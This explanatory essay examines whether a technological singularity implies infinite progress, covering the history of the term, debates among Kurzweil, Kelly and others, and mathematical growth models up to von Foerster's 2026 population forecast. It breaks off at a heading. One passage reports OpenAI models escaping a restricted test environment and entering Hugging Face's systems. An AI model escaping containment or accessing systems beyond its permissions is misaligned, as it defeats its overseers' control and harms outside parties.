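# Does a technological singularity require infinitely fast progress?

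## What do people mean by a technological singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI), advances so far or so fast that people can no longer predict it, steer it or go on living as they did before. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well-behaved. The best-known kind is a point where the function goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Because of this origin, critics have objected for at least twenty years that nothing in the real world, including progress, can become infinite. Defenders reply that they never claimed it would.

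The technology writer Kevin Kelly and the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued publicly about this in 2006. Kelly called the mathematical singularity an illusion in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in The Technium directed mainly at Kurzweil and his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil (2006) answered in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". Judging between them requires a few terms for growth and some knowledge of what earlier writers meant by "singularity".

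### The vocabulary of growth

Take the number of computers, or nodes, on a network. The *level* is how many there are at a given moment. The *rate of progress* is the number gained per unit of time, and the *growth rate* is that gain as a share of the present level. The *doubling time* is how long the level takes to double. Growth is *exponential* when the growth rate stays constant, in which case the doubling time stays constant too. Kurzweil's reply contains a handy example: the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, which in his telling had 10,000 nodes, doubled in size within a year, and then doubled twice more to reach 80,000. Ten years at that pace look like this:

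| Year | Level (nodes) | Rate of progress (nodes gained over the next year) | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% a year | 1 year |
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100% a year | 1 year |
| 2 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 100% a year | 1 year |
| 10 | 10,240,000 | 10,240,000 | 100% a year | 1 year |

People who call progress "accelerating" sometimes mean that the rate of progress is rising and sometimes that the growth rate is. Here, with the number of nodes doubling every year, the rate of progress rises about a thousandfold in a decade while the growth rate stays constant. The number of nodes is also finite at every date. A hundred years of doubling would turn 10,000 nodes into roughly 10^34.

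A *literal singularity*, also called a finite-time singularity, is a finite date at which a modelled quantity, or its rate of change, becomes infinite. Exponential growth never produces one. For the quantity itself to become infinite on a particular date, its doubling times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into the time remaining. Some equations behave this way, but most of the people who popularised the term were not writing equations.

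### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the term in this sense is in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which made it look as though history was nearing "some essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave the idea only one sentence, and he didn't describe anything becoming infinite.

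In mathematics, an essential singularity does not mean growth to infinity. A function that grows without bound as it nears a point from every direction has a pole there, whereas near an essential singularity it approaches no single value, finite or infinite. One sentence is too little to show whether Ulam or von Neumann intended the technical term. On the next page, though, Ulam described von Neumann's way of forecasting from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. Singularities can obstruct such extensions, so a limit on prediction is a plausible reading of the remark, but not an established one.

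The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

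The claim here is that machines will surpass people. Good's abstract adds a limit on prediction, because ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones on principles that Good declines to guess. The argument does not require infinite progress. It does not specify how much better each machine is than the last, or how long each takes to design, so it is consistent with improvements that dwindle as well as improvements that keep accelerating forever. Researchers now call this loop *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. An *intelligence explosion* is a sharp acceleration of AI progress driven by that loop, and the term does not imply that anything becomes infinite.

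Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to the creation of superhuman intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. In the column, he compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He gave a fuller account at a NASA symposium ten years later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain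 itself.

Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity. He thought von Neumann had still been talking about ordinary progress, which without such minds would bring only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. With them, he expected progress to run much faster and to include the creation of yet more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this to an earlier change in evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought superhuman minds would open a similar gap between themselves and people. He used the word "singularity" for a point "where our models must be discarded", and could offer only analogies for what would follow a month or two later.

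In his 1993 essay, Vinge claims both that machines or enhanced minds will surpass people and that prediction will fail. He doesn't claim that intelligence or progress will become infinite, and he describes the shape of the change as "an exponential runaway". Still, someone else might derive a literal singularity from a loop in which each round takes less time than the one before. Kelly came close to doing so when he described Vinge's curve as one that "appears to approach the straight up limit of infinity", an interpretation that doesn't appear in Vinge's 1993 essay.

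Kurzweil moved the emphasis from minds to trends. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and to merge with human intelligence around 2045, based on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Sandberg describes the law in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Each stage of an evolutionary process yields more capable methods, which people use to build the next stage, so progress speeds up exponentially. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. This makes the growth *super-exponential*, meaning that the growth rate rises without limit and the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential. Even so, its value on any given date is finite. Kurzweil predicts a profound transformation that is hard to see past from this side, during which machine intelligence overtakes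 human intelligence.

### Is the singularity always near?

Kelly's complaint starts from the fact that the apparent bend in an exponential curve depends on where the chart ends. On an ordinary chart, the curve stays near the bottom for most of its length and then turns sharply upwards near the right-hand edge, as if something had happened there. Extending the chart by ten years and shrinking the vertical scale to fit flattens the old bend and produces a new one near the new edge. In the Arpanet figures, year 10 differs from year 0 only in the size of the numbers. Someone living at any date on the curve would see the same steep rise just ahead, which is why Kelly calls the singularity a phantom that is always near and never comes.

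Kelly's second example was a Kurzweil chart that shows major turning points in biological and technological evolution falling along a straight line. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. Kurzweil had stopped the line about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, the singularity appeared to be happening right then. Kelly pointed out that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, the singularity would have appeared to be happening in that year.

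Kurzweil and Kelly agreed on this more than either acknowledged. Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" for the reasons Kelly had given. A logarithmic scale of years before the present never reaches zero, so a chart of this type always appears to lead to the date when it was drawn. Kurzweil argued that a straight line on a logarithmic chart can be safely extended only if time is on a linear scale and the technologies behind the trend will not run out. Kelly had slightly confused the matter by saying that an exponential becomes a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, when this happens on a chart with only one.

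Kurzweil also conceded that exponential growth is smooth, that it looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity "is not a discrete event", but he argued that the consequences depend on the level reached. When the Arpanet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, it interested a few thousand scientists. When the network grew from 10 million to 80 million a decade later, the effects were far larger, though the curve had the same shape. If that is right, the date worth marking is when the level passes something people care about, such as machines becoming able to do all the work of designing better machines, and the shape of the curve alone can't identify that date.

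Kelly's argument does not apply to thresholds of that sort, because an exponential reaches a fixed level at the same point however anyone draws the axes. His best answer to them is that people inside a great transition cannot see it. He suggests that nobody in the generations that acquired language noticed it happening, and that the change looks like a break only afterwards. That may well be true, but it leaves open whether there was anything to notice. The argument from the moving bend also fails for curves that have a literal singularity, because the date of the singularity stays the same when someone extends the chart.

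Kurzweil's reply is weakest on the black hole comparison. He says the metaphor refers to the event horizon, the boundary that no ordinary signal can escape from behind. In his account, densities there are large enough to block the view but not infinite, and people outside can still reason about what lies beyond. There is no reason to doubt that Kurzweil meant this. But physicists call that boundary a horizon and use "singularity" for the centre, where the equations of general relativity give an infinite density, so a reader who associates the word with infinity has not misunderstood the physics. Vinge's earlier *Omni* column also made the comparison with the centre of a black hole.

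### Nine meanings in one catalogue

Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed the field and wrote that the term had "an unfortunately large number of meanings", counting nine.

| Meaning | What happens | Proponents Sandberg lists |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
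| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of newer technology | Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds smarter than human ones | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer predict the future from what they now know | Vernor Vinge |
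| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over, for instance artificial successors to humanity | Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings higher payoffs and more instability, until a crisis changes the dynamics | Sornette, West |
| Inflection point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment it begins to slow | Extropian FAQ, T. Modis |
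| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time | Few, if any |

Only the last of these is a literal singularity, and Sandberg doubts that anybody finds it plausible. The one exception he can think of is the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, in which a collapsing universe reaches an infinite information state at its final moment. The infinity arrives in finite physical time but not in finite experienced time, and nothing comes after it. The inflection point is close to the opposite of infinite progress, because it places the singularity at the moment when progress stops accelerating.

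Sandberg reduces the nine meanings to three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. One can occur without another. Technology could double every two years for a century without producing a mind smarter than a person's, and a superhuman mind could arrive after a long stretch of slow, steady progress. Many writers still mix the meanings, and Sandberg counts Vinge among them. He also says the confusion leads some readers to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

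### The word in 2026

Leaders of AI companies have recently begun to speak of the singularity in the present tense. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, he was describing the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal for the event. Elon Musk posted on 22 July that "We are in the Singularity". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said much the same on a podcast days later, and *What is the AI singularity?* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes him as adding that people used to talk about this moment at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the claim in October in a speech to the International Monetary Fund titled *Inside the Event Horizon*. In the newsletter that carries the speech, *In which I tell the IMF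 the Singularity has begun*, Clark (2026) writes that the world is in "the early stages of the singularity" and that economists and officials should expect significant, rapid change.

None of these statements involves an infinite quantity. Altman had explained his view at more length in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay arguing that humanity had already passed the event horizon and that the transformation would come gradually as AI took on more research and coding. He called what existed then a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and Shivam notes that he distinguished this from a system that rewrites its own code with no human involved. In 2026 he again described the moment as part of one long exponential with no single tipping point. Kelly's objection therefore applies to him. If progress is one exponential, the curve alone gives no reason to say "now" in 2026 rather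 than in 2016, so the claim has to rest on some threshold that AI has crossed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used the word in a more extreme sense in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. There "the Singularity" means the idea that a superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days. Amodei rejects this idea because making hardware and running biological experiments take time. Even in this sense, the change would be almost instant but not infinitely fast.

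Sceptics have not relied on infinite progress either. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he then tries several definitions himself: growth beyond human control, the merging of people with machines, a future nobody can foresee, and Good's machine that far surpasses any person. He finds that the world of July 2026 meets none of them. Part of that summer's dispute was about an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marcus answers that people at OpenAI had launched the test with the usual safeguards off, so it was not evidence of a technology beyond control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a reason why such disputes may be hard to settle. In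 remarks that appear in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the event horizon and is cut off for good from the rest of the universe, while everything seems the same as before. His comparison combines, twenty years later, Kurzweil's metaphor with Kelly's point that nobody inside such a transition can see it.

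### Why the literal reading persists

The defenders have the stronger historical argument. Ulam, Good and Vinge did not predict anything infinite in the texts that shaped the idea, Kurzweil explicitly denied it, and the executives who use the word today mean something even looser. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, notes in a footnote that people now commonly use "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, including one whose growth has no mathematical singularity. According to the report, only *hyperbolic growth* leads to an actual singularity. This is super-exponential growth of the form 1/(t* − t)^p, which becomes infinite at the date t*.

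But it goes too far to reply that nobody ever meant infinite progress. The same report traces the idea of hyperbolic growth through AI self-improvement to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. It says that this possibility led Kurzweil to devote two books to the Singularity, and calls it the basis for many scenarios of an intelligence explosion, citing Good's paper among its references. Kurzweil's answer to Kelly shows that he thought he was describing exponential growth. If a careful report can credit him with a curve that reaches infinity, ordinary readers can hardly be blamed for doing the same. Hardly anyone in Sandberg's survey believes in infinite progress, yet several of the growth models he reviews produce it. He defends these models as possibly accurate for the near future, even though they must break down before the date when they reach infinity. Genewein and colleagues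 similarly regard sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption. They expect frictions in any finite system to flatten the curve into an S-shape well before the singularity, though nobody yet knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

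## Which models of growth reach infinity in a finite time?

Google DeepMind's report traces a model of hyperbolic growth to Ray Solomonoff. For decades, human engineers doubled the speed of computers at fairly regular intervals. Suppose AI systems running on those same computers take over the engineers' work. When the computers double in speed, the AI engineers also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) puts numbers on a simplified version of this idea. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The infinite sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … equals 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

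Each doubling takes half of the remaining time. After n doublings, the computers are 2^n times as fast as at the start, and 4/2^n years remain. At the end of each doubling, the speed relative to the start is therefore 4/(4 − t), where t is the number of years since the start. This is hyperbolic growth with t* = 4 and p = 1. After ten doublings, the computers are about a thousand times as fast and a day and a half remains. After twenty, they are about a million times as fast and two minutes remain.

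Shorter and shorter doublings don't always produce infinite speed in a finite time. If each doubling takes nine-tenths as long as the one before, again starting from two years, the speed still becomes infinite, but later, after 20 years. If the nth doubling instead takes 2/n years, the doublings take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5 years, and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the computers keep speeding up while their speed remains finite on every date.

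The four-year series is Ord's simplification. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, tracked two quantities. One was the size of the computer science community, N, counting machines as well as people and starting at 1. The other was the computing power that a dollar buys, x, which also started at 1. People spend money on artificial computer scientists at a rate R, so the community grows at the rate dN/dt = Rx. The growth rate of x is proportional to N, and Solomonoff chose the constant so that an all-human community would double the computing power per dollar every four years. The two equations combine into

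dN/dt = 0.087(N² − 1) + R.

The N² arises because a larger community lowers the price of computing faster, and cheaper computing buys a larger community. For any positive R, N becomes infinite in a finite time. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff gave the time to infinity in that case as 4.62 years. With a tenth of the spending it was 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it was 21.51 years, less than five times as long as in the first case. Solving the equation exactly shortens each of these times by a month or two.

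Solomonoff did not believe that growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations stop being valid as the date approaches. He thought the model's likely weak point was its assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had happened only because people kept introducing radically new technologies, first vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. He still thought the model was useful before that point. "Though infinity is a bit high", he considered at least a hundredfold growth in the community's capacity very likely within the eleven years.

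### Solving the equation

The N² in Solomonoff's model is one case of a more general growth law,

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε).

Here A is the level of some technology, dA/dt is its rate of progress, c is a positive constant, and ε determines how strongly the level feeds back into its own growth. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is cA^ε. If ε is positive, the growth rate rises as the technology improves. To find the level at every date, starting from A0 at time 0:

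1. Put everything that involves A on one side: A^(−1−ε) dA = c dt.
2. Integrate both sides, from A0 to A on the left and from 0 to t on the right: (A0^(−ε) − A^(−ε))/ε = ct.
3. Rearrange: A^(−ε) = A0^(−ε) − εct.

When ε is positive, A^(−ε) is one divided by a positive power of A, so it shrinks as A grows. The right-hand side falls in a straight line and hits zero at

T* = 1/(εcA0^ε).

A becomes infinite at time T*, when 1/A^ε reaches zero. The full solution is A = A0 × (T*/(T* − t))^(1/ε), which is again the hyperbolic form, with p = 1/ε.

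Since cA0^ε is the starting growth rate, T* = 1/(ε × starting growth rate). The same formula gives the time remaining at any later moment if the growth rate at that moment is used, because the equation doesn't depend on the date. With ε = 1 and a current growth rate of 50% a year, infinity is two years away. When the growth rate reaches 100% a year, infinity is one year away.

If ε is zero, step 2 would divide by zero, so the integral needs a different rule. The equation is then dA/dt = cA, which integrates to ln(A/A0) = ct, so A = A0e^(ct). This is exponential growth, and A is finite at every date. If ε is negative, the right-hand side in step 3 rises instead of falling, and A grows only as a power of time. With ε = −1/2 it eventually grows like t², and with ε = −1 it grows linearly. In both cases the growth rate keeps falling, but A still eventually passes every level.

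In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) used algebra software to explore the boundary at ε = 0. Surprised that changing the exponent on A from 1 to 2 produced a singularity, he examined the exponents in between. He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found that, if A starts at 1, the singularity comes at t = n. An exponent of 2 puts it at t = 1, and an exponent of 1.01 puts it at t = 100. As the exponent falls toward 1, the singularity moves arbitrarily far into the future, but it disappears only when the exponent reaches 1.

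### How automated research leads to the equation

The exponent may look arbitrary, but a standard economic model of research produces it. The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to explain why technology grows as it does. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write a version for AI as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of effective research labour.

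The exponent λ describes how much extra labour speeds up progress at a given moment. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In Jones's version λ is at most 1, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of software quality, A, is E^λ/A^β, so with β = 1 and a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A halves the growth rate. A fixed research community could not sustain even exponential growth in this model. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential population growth.

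The returns ratio is r = λ/β. If research labour keeps doubling at a steady pace, software quality settles into doubling r times for every doubling of labour.

Automation closes the loop. On a fixed stock of chips, software that runs twice as efficiently can do the work of twice as many researchers. If AI does all the research, E = kA, where k depends on the chips available, and the model becomes

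dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

This is the equation solved above, with c = k^λ and ε = λ − β, which also equals β(r − 1). Infinity therefore falls on a finite date exactly when r is greater than 1. In that case, doubling the number of AI researchers eventually more than doubles the quality of the software, and this in turn more than doubles the number of AI researchers. When r is below 1, each trip round the loop returns less than went in, and growth is slower than exponential. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent 1 + ε, so his threshold of 1 is the same threshold in a different notation.)

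The derivation assumes full automation and no growth in computing power. It also assumes that better software joins the research effort instantly, with no generation time (the time one round of the loop takes). Ord cautions that A in models of this type measures computational efficiency, so the models describe an ever larger supply of labour at the same level of ability, which he calls an "efficiency explosion". He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research on becoming more intelligent, but he says there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

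### An example that ends after 16.65 months

For their illustrations, Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are the central estimates in a working paper by Chan and colleagues. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the labour speeds up progress by a factor of 2.6, more than Jones's version of the model allows. The other numbers follow in three steps:

1. The exponent is ε = 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.39, and the returns ratio is r = 1.40/1.01 = 1.386.
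2. A doubling time of 4.5 months corresponds to a starting growth rate of 0.693/4.5 = 0.154 per month, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.
3. Infinity comes at T* = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months.

On this curve the software is 26 times better after a year and about 4,100 times better after 16 months. Steady doubling every 4.5 months would make it 6 times better after a year and 12 times better after 16 months.

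"A 4.5-month doubling time" can describe either the initial growth rate or the length of the first doubling. On this curve it describes the initial rate, and because that rate starts rising immediately, the first doubling takes only 3.94 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity at 19.00 months instead. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, so the doubling times shrink more slowly than in the series that adds up to four years. According to Li and colleagues, Chan and colleagues added up only the first nine of these doublings, which take about seventeen months and improve the software 512-fold. The infinitely many doublings after them would take less than two more months in total. Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down.

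Li and colleagues say that their numbers are not forecasts, and the formula for T* supports this, because the date depends on the difference between λ and β, both of which are uncertain. Raising β from 1.01 to 1.31 lengthens the time to infinity from 16.65 months to six years, and at 1.40 the model never reaches infinity. To show the effect of this uncertainty, they let r vary over a range that matches one estimate, with a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094. In about 74% of cases, r is above 1. Half of those cases reach infinity within 17.3 months, but 15% take more than five years. The average wait when r is above 1 is infinite, even though each wait is finite, because values of r barely above 1 put the date arbitrarily far away.

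The date also varies by chance, because in the paper's main model separate improvements arrive at random moments, and more often as the software gets better. This randomness affects when the model reaches infinity, but whether it does so in a finite time still depends only on whether r is above 1. With r = 1.386 and improvements that each double the quality of the software, the model reaches infinity after 19 months on average, and 90% of the time it takes between roughly 10 and 32 months.

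### A test for any growth law

Nothing guarantees that progress depends on a fixed power of A. Ord therefore considers any law of the form dA/dt = f(A), in which the rate of progress depends in some way on the level already reached. At level A, progress runs at f(A) per unit of time, so the next small step upwards, dA, takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for all the steps, from the starting level to infinity, gives

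T* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to infinity.

If this integral converges, its value is the date on which A becomes infinite; otherwise, A never becomes infinite. Ord also requires f(A) to be positive at every level, since otherwise progress would stop before A became infinite. Mathematicians call the convergence requirement the Osgood condition.

For f(A) = cA^(1+ε) with ε above zero, the integral equals 1/(εcA0^ε), the same date as before. For exponential growth, the integral gives a logarithm that rises without limit, so A does not reach infinity in a finite time.

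Because the integral runs over every level up to infinity, no finite stretch of progress can show whether it converges. A technology could follow the A² law through a millionfold improvement and then settle into exponential growth, in which case the integral would diverge and there would be no singularity. A period of weak growth can also come before a singularity if later growth is strong enough. Ord concludes that measured returns above the threshold are only limited evidence of an approaching singularity, unless one already has strong reasons to assume a particular formula.

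The result is the same whether one measures A or its logarithm, because if A becomes infinite on some date, so does log A. Whether growth is exponential, however, depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which players use for rankings, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially.

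### Faster than every exponential, but never infinite

Among laws that use a fixed power of A, any growth faster than exponential leads to infinity on a finite date. This is a peculiarity of power laws. Ord's counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A,

starting from a level above 1. The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A grows, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. To solve the equation, let u = log A. The rate of progress of u is the growth rate of A, which is log A, or u itself. So du/dt = u, which means that u grows exponentially, and the solution is A = A0^(e^t). This is double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

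Starting from 10 and measuring time in years, A reaches about 520 after one year, 10^20 after three and 10^148 after five. After ten years it has about 22,000 digits, and it remains finite at every later date. The convergence test gives the same result, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which grows extremely slowly but without limit. Each doubling adds the same amount to log A, so the nth doubling eventually takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, as in the series 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, ….

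The table arranges several laws from slowest to fastest feedback. Most of them come from a longer list in Ord's appendix.

| Rate of progress, f(A) | Level over time (approximate shape) | Growth rate | Infinite on a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | t | Falls | No |
| √A | t² | Falls | No |
| A | e^t | Constant | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | Rises without limit | No |
| A (log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Infinite at t* | Yes |
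| A^1.39 | 1/(t* − t)^2.56 | Infinite at t* | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Infinite at t* | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | Infinite at t* | Yes |

The last law's curve stays below every hyperbola for almost the whole time, but it still reaches infinity because nearly all of its growth happens at the very end.

A rising growth rate alone is therefore weak evidence of a literal singularity. Ord imagines a measure of AI that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is super-exponential but finite on every date. Someone who knew only the power-law models would mistake this for hyperbolic growth.

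### Moravec's threshold and Kurzweil's preference

Moravec had found the same gap between exponential and hyperbolic growth more than twenty years earlier, in a 2003 note. He multiplied A by 1 + log A and got a "vastly fast double exponential, but without a singularity". When he squared the factor 1 + log A, the singularity came back. Without the square, multiplying by a further factor, the logarithm of a logarithm, gave a triple exponential, which is also finite on every date. Each extra logarithmic factor added another exponential, and raising the last factor to any power above 1 restored the singularity. Moravec guessed that the limit of an endless product of such factors would be a function barely faster than A itself, and only "infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity".

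The same threshold applies to successive generations of machines, each of which designs the next. Suppose the nth generation works n times as fast as the first, so it designs its successor in 1/n of the time. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the nth generation works n² times as fast, the total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which converges to about 1.64 times the first generation's design time. According to Ord, Moravec noticed that a quadratic speed-up was enough for a singularity and a linear one was not, and then found that the border between them was a speed-up of n × log n × log(log n) and so on, with ever more nested logarithms. Anything clearly above the border leads to a singularity, and exponential improvement from one generation to the next, as in the series that adds up to four years, is far above it.

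Ord reports that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil called the A log A law more plausible than any power above 1, because it does not reach infinity in a finite time. He found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. His preference fits the law of accelerating returns as Sandberg describes it, since under A log A the growth rate itself rises exponentially. According to the DeepMind report, hyperbolic growth first drew Kurzweil to the subject. If so, by 2003 he had considered the equation that produces hyperbolic growth and preferred A log A.

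Ord derives A log A with a simple argument that Kurzweil had also used. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total because researchers learn a little from one another, the combined rate of progress is A log A. It is unclear whether this law is realistic, because a slight change to it produces a different kind of growth. Changing A log A to A^1.01 log A produces a singularity, while changing it to A^0.99 log A makes growth slower than exponential in the long run. A small amount of duplicated effort, or ideas that become slightly harder to find, could make the second change. Economists already call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because it requires an exponent of exactly 1, and A log A seems to require a still finer balance.

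Ord replies that the knife-edge argument assumes a power law from the start, and so considers only how likely one particular exponent is. Someone who does not know the formula has no reason to give A log A a probability of zero. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that the law is possible. Ord says the case would be little more than an interesting footnote if it rested on these equations alone. He gives it much more weight only because of what happens when a model includes the generation time.

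### Two kinds of growth explosion

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates increase without bound but stay finite at any point in time. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, which is a literal singularity. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, adopt both terms and also consider a milder possibility, a permanent increase in the growth rate like the one that followed the Industrial Revolution.

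Aghion and colleagues also sort earlier writers into the two types. They place Kurzweil in Type I, which agrees with his position in the 2003 exchange. They say that Vinge's 1993 essay appears to predict a Type II explosion. They also say that Vinge and Good associated the intelligence explosion with infinite intelligence in finite time, but neither man's text predicts anything infinite. Solomonoff, whom they cite for the mathematics of Type II, did write down a Type II model, though he rejected the final part of its prediction.

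In their models, the type of explosion depends on what machines take over. In the first case, machines do all the work of producing goods, while technology, A, improves at a steady exponential pace for other reasons. Output is then A × K, where K is the stock of machines and other capital. People invest part of the output in more machines, and each machine produces more as technology improves. The growth rate of output rises in step with A, so it grows exponentially. This is a Type I explosion, with the same double exponential shape as A log A.

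Now suppose that machines also do all the research. Ideas then grow according to dA/dt = K × A^φ, where φ is positive if past ideas make new ones easier to produce. If K grew exactly as fast as A, the equation would become dA/dt = A^(1+φ), and A would reach infinity at time 1/(φA0^φ). K grows more slowly than A because it accumulates from saved output, but Aghion and colleagues prove that A still reaches infinity in a finite time. Its growth rate rises at least as fast as A^(φ/2), and a growth rate that rises with any positive power of A is enough for a Type II explosion.

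Output can become infinite on a finite date even without full automation. In another of their examples, this happens when machines do half of the tasks in production and half of the tasks in research, if new ideas raise output strongly enough. The result depends on how easily plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. In their standard case this is harder, so the remaining human tasks hold back growth, and growth rates do not explode unless machines can do every task.

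## What happened to the forecast of infinite population for 13 November 2026?

None of the models of automated research has yet reached its predicted date for infinity, but a much older model of human population has. In *Doomsday*, published in the journal *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

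### A curve through 24 estimates

Most populations slow down as they grow. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their number rises, and the population levels off. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they communicate. They can join forces until the whole species acts as one player in a game against nature, and a larger team plays better. The authors therefore let the growth rate rise with N, the number of people:

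growth rate = a × N^(1/k).

This is the power law that reaches infinity on a finite date, with 1/k in place of ε. To find the constants, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and looked for the values that fitted best. The exponent k came out at 0.99, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to N. The fitted curve, with t as the calendar year, is

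N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The figure 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. But the figure's margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the data were too imprecise to identify a year, let alone a day.

The table compares the formula, worked out for the start of each year, with rounded United Nations estimates of the real population.

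| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Growth rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% a year |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% a year |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% a year |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% a year |

### Thirty years ahead of schedule

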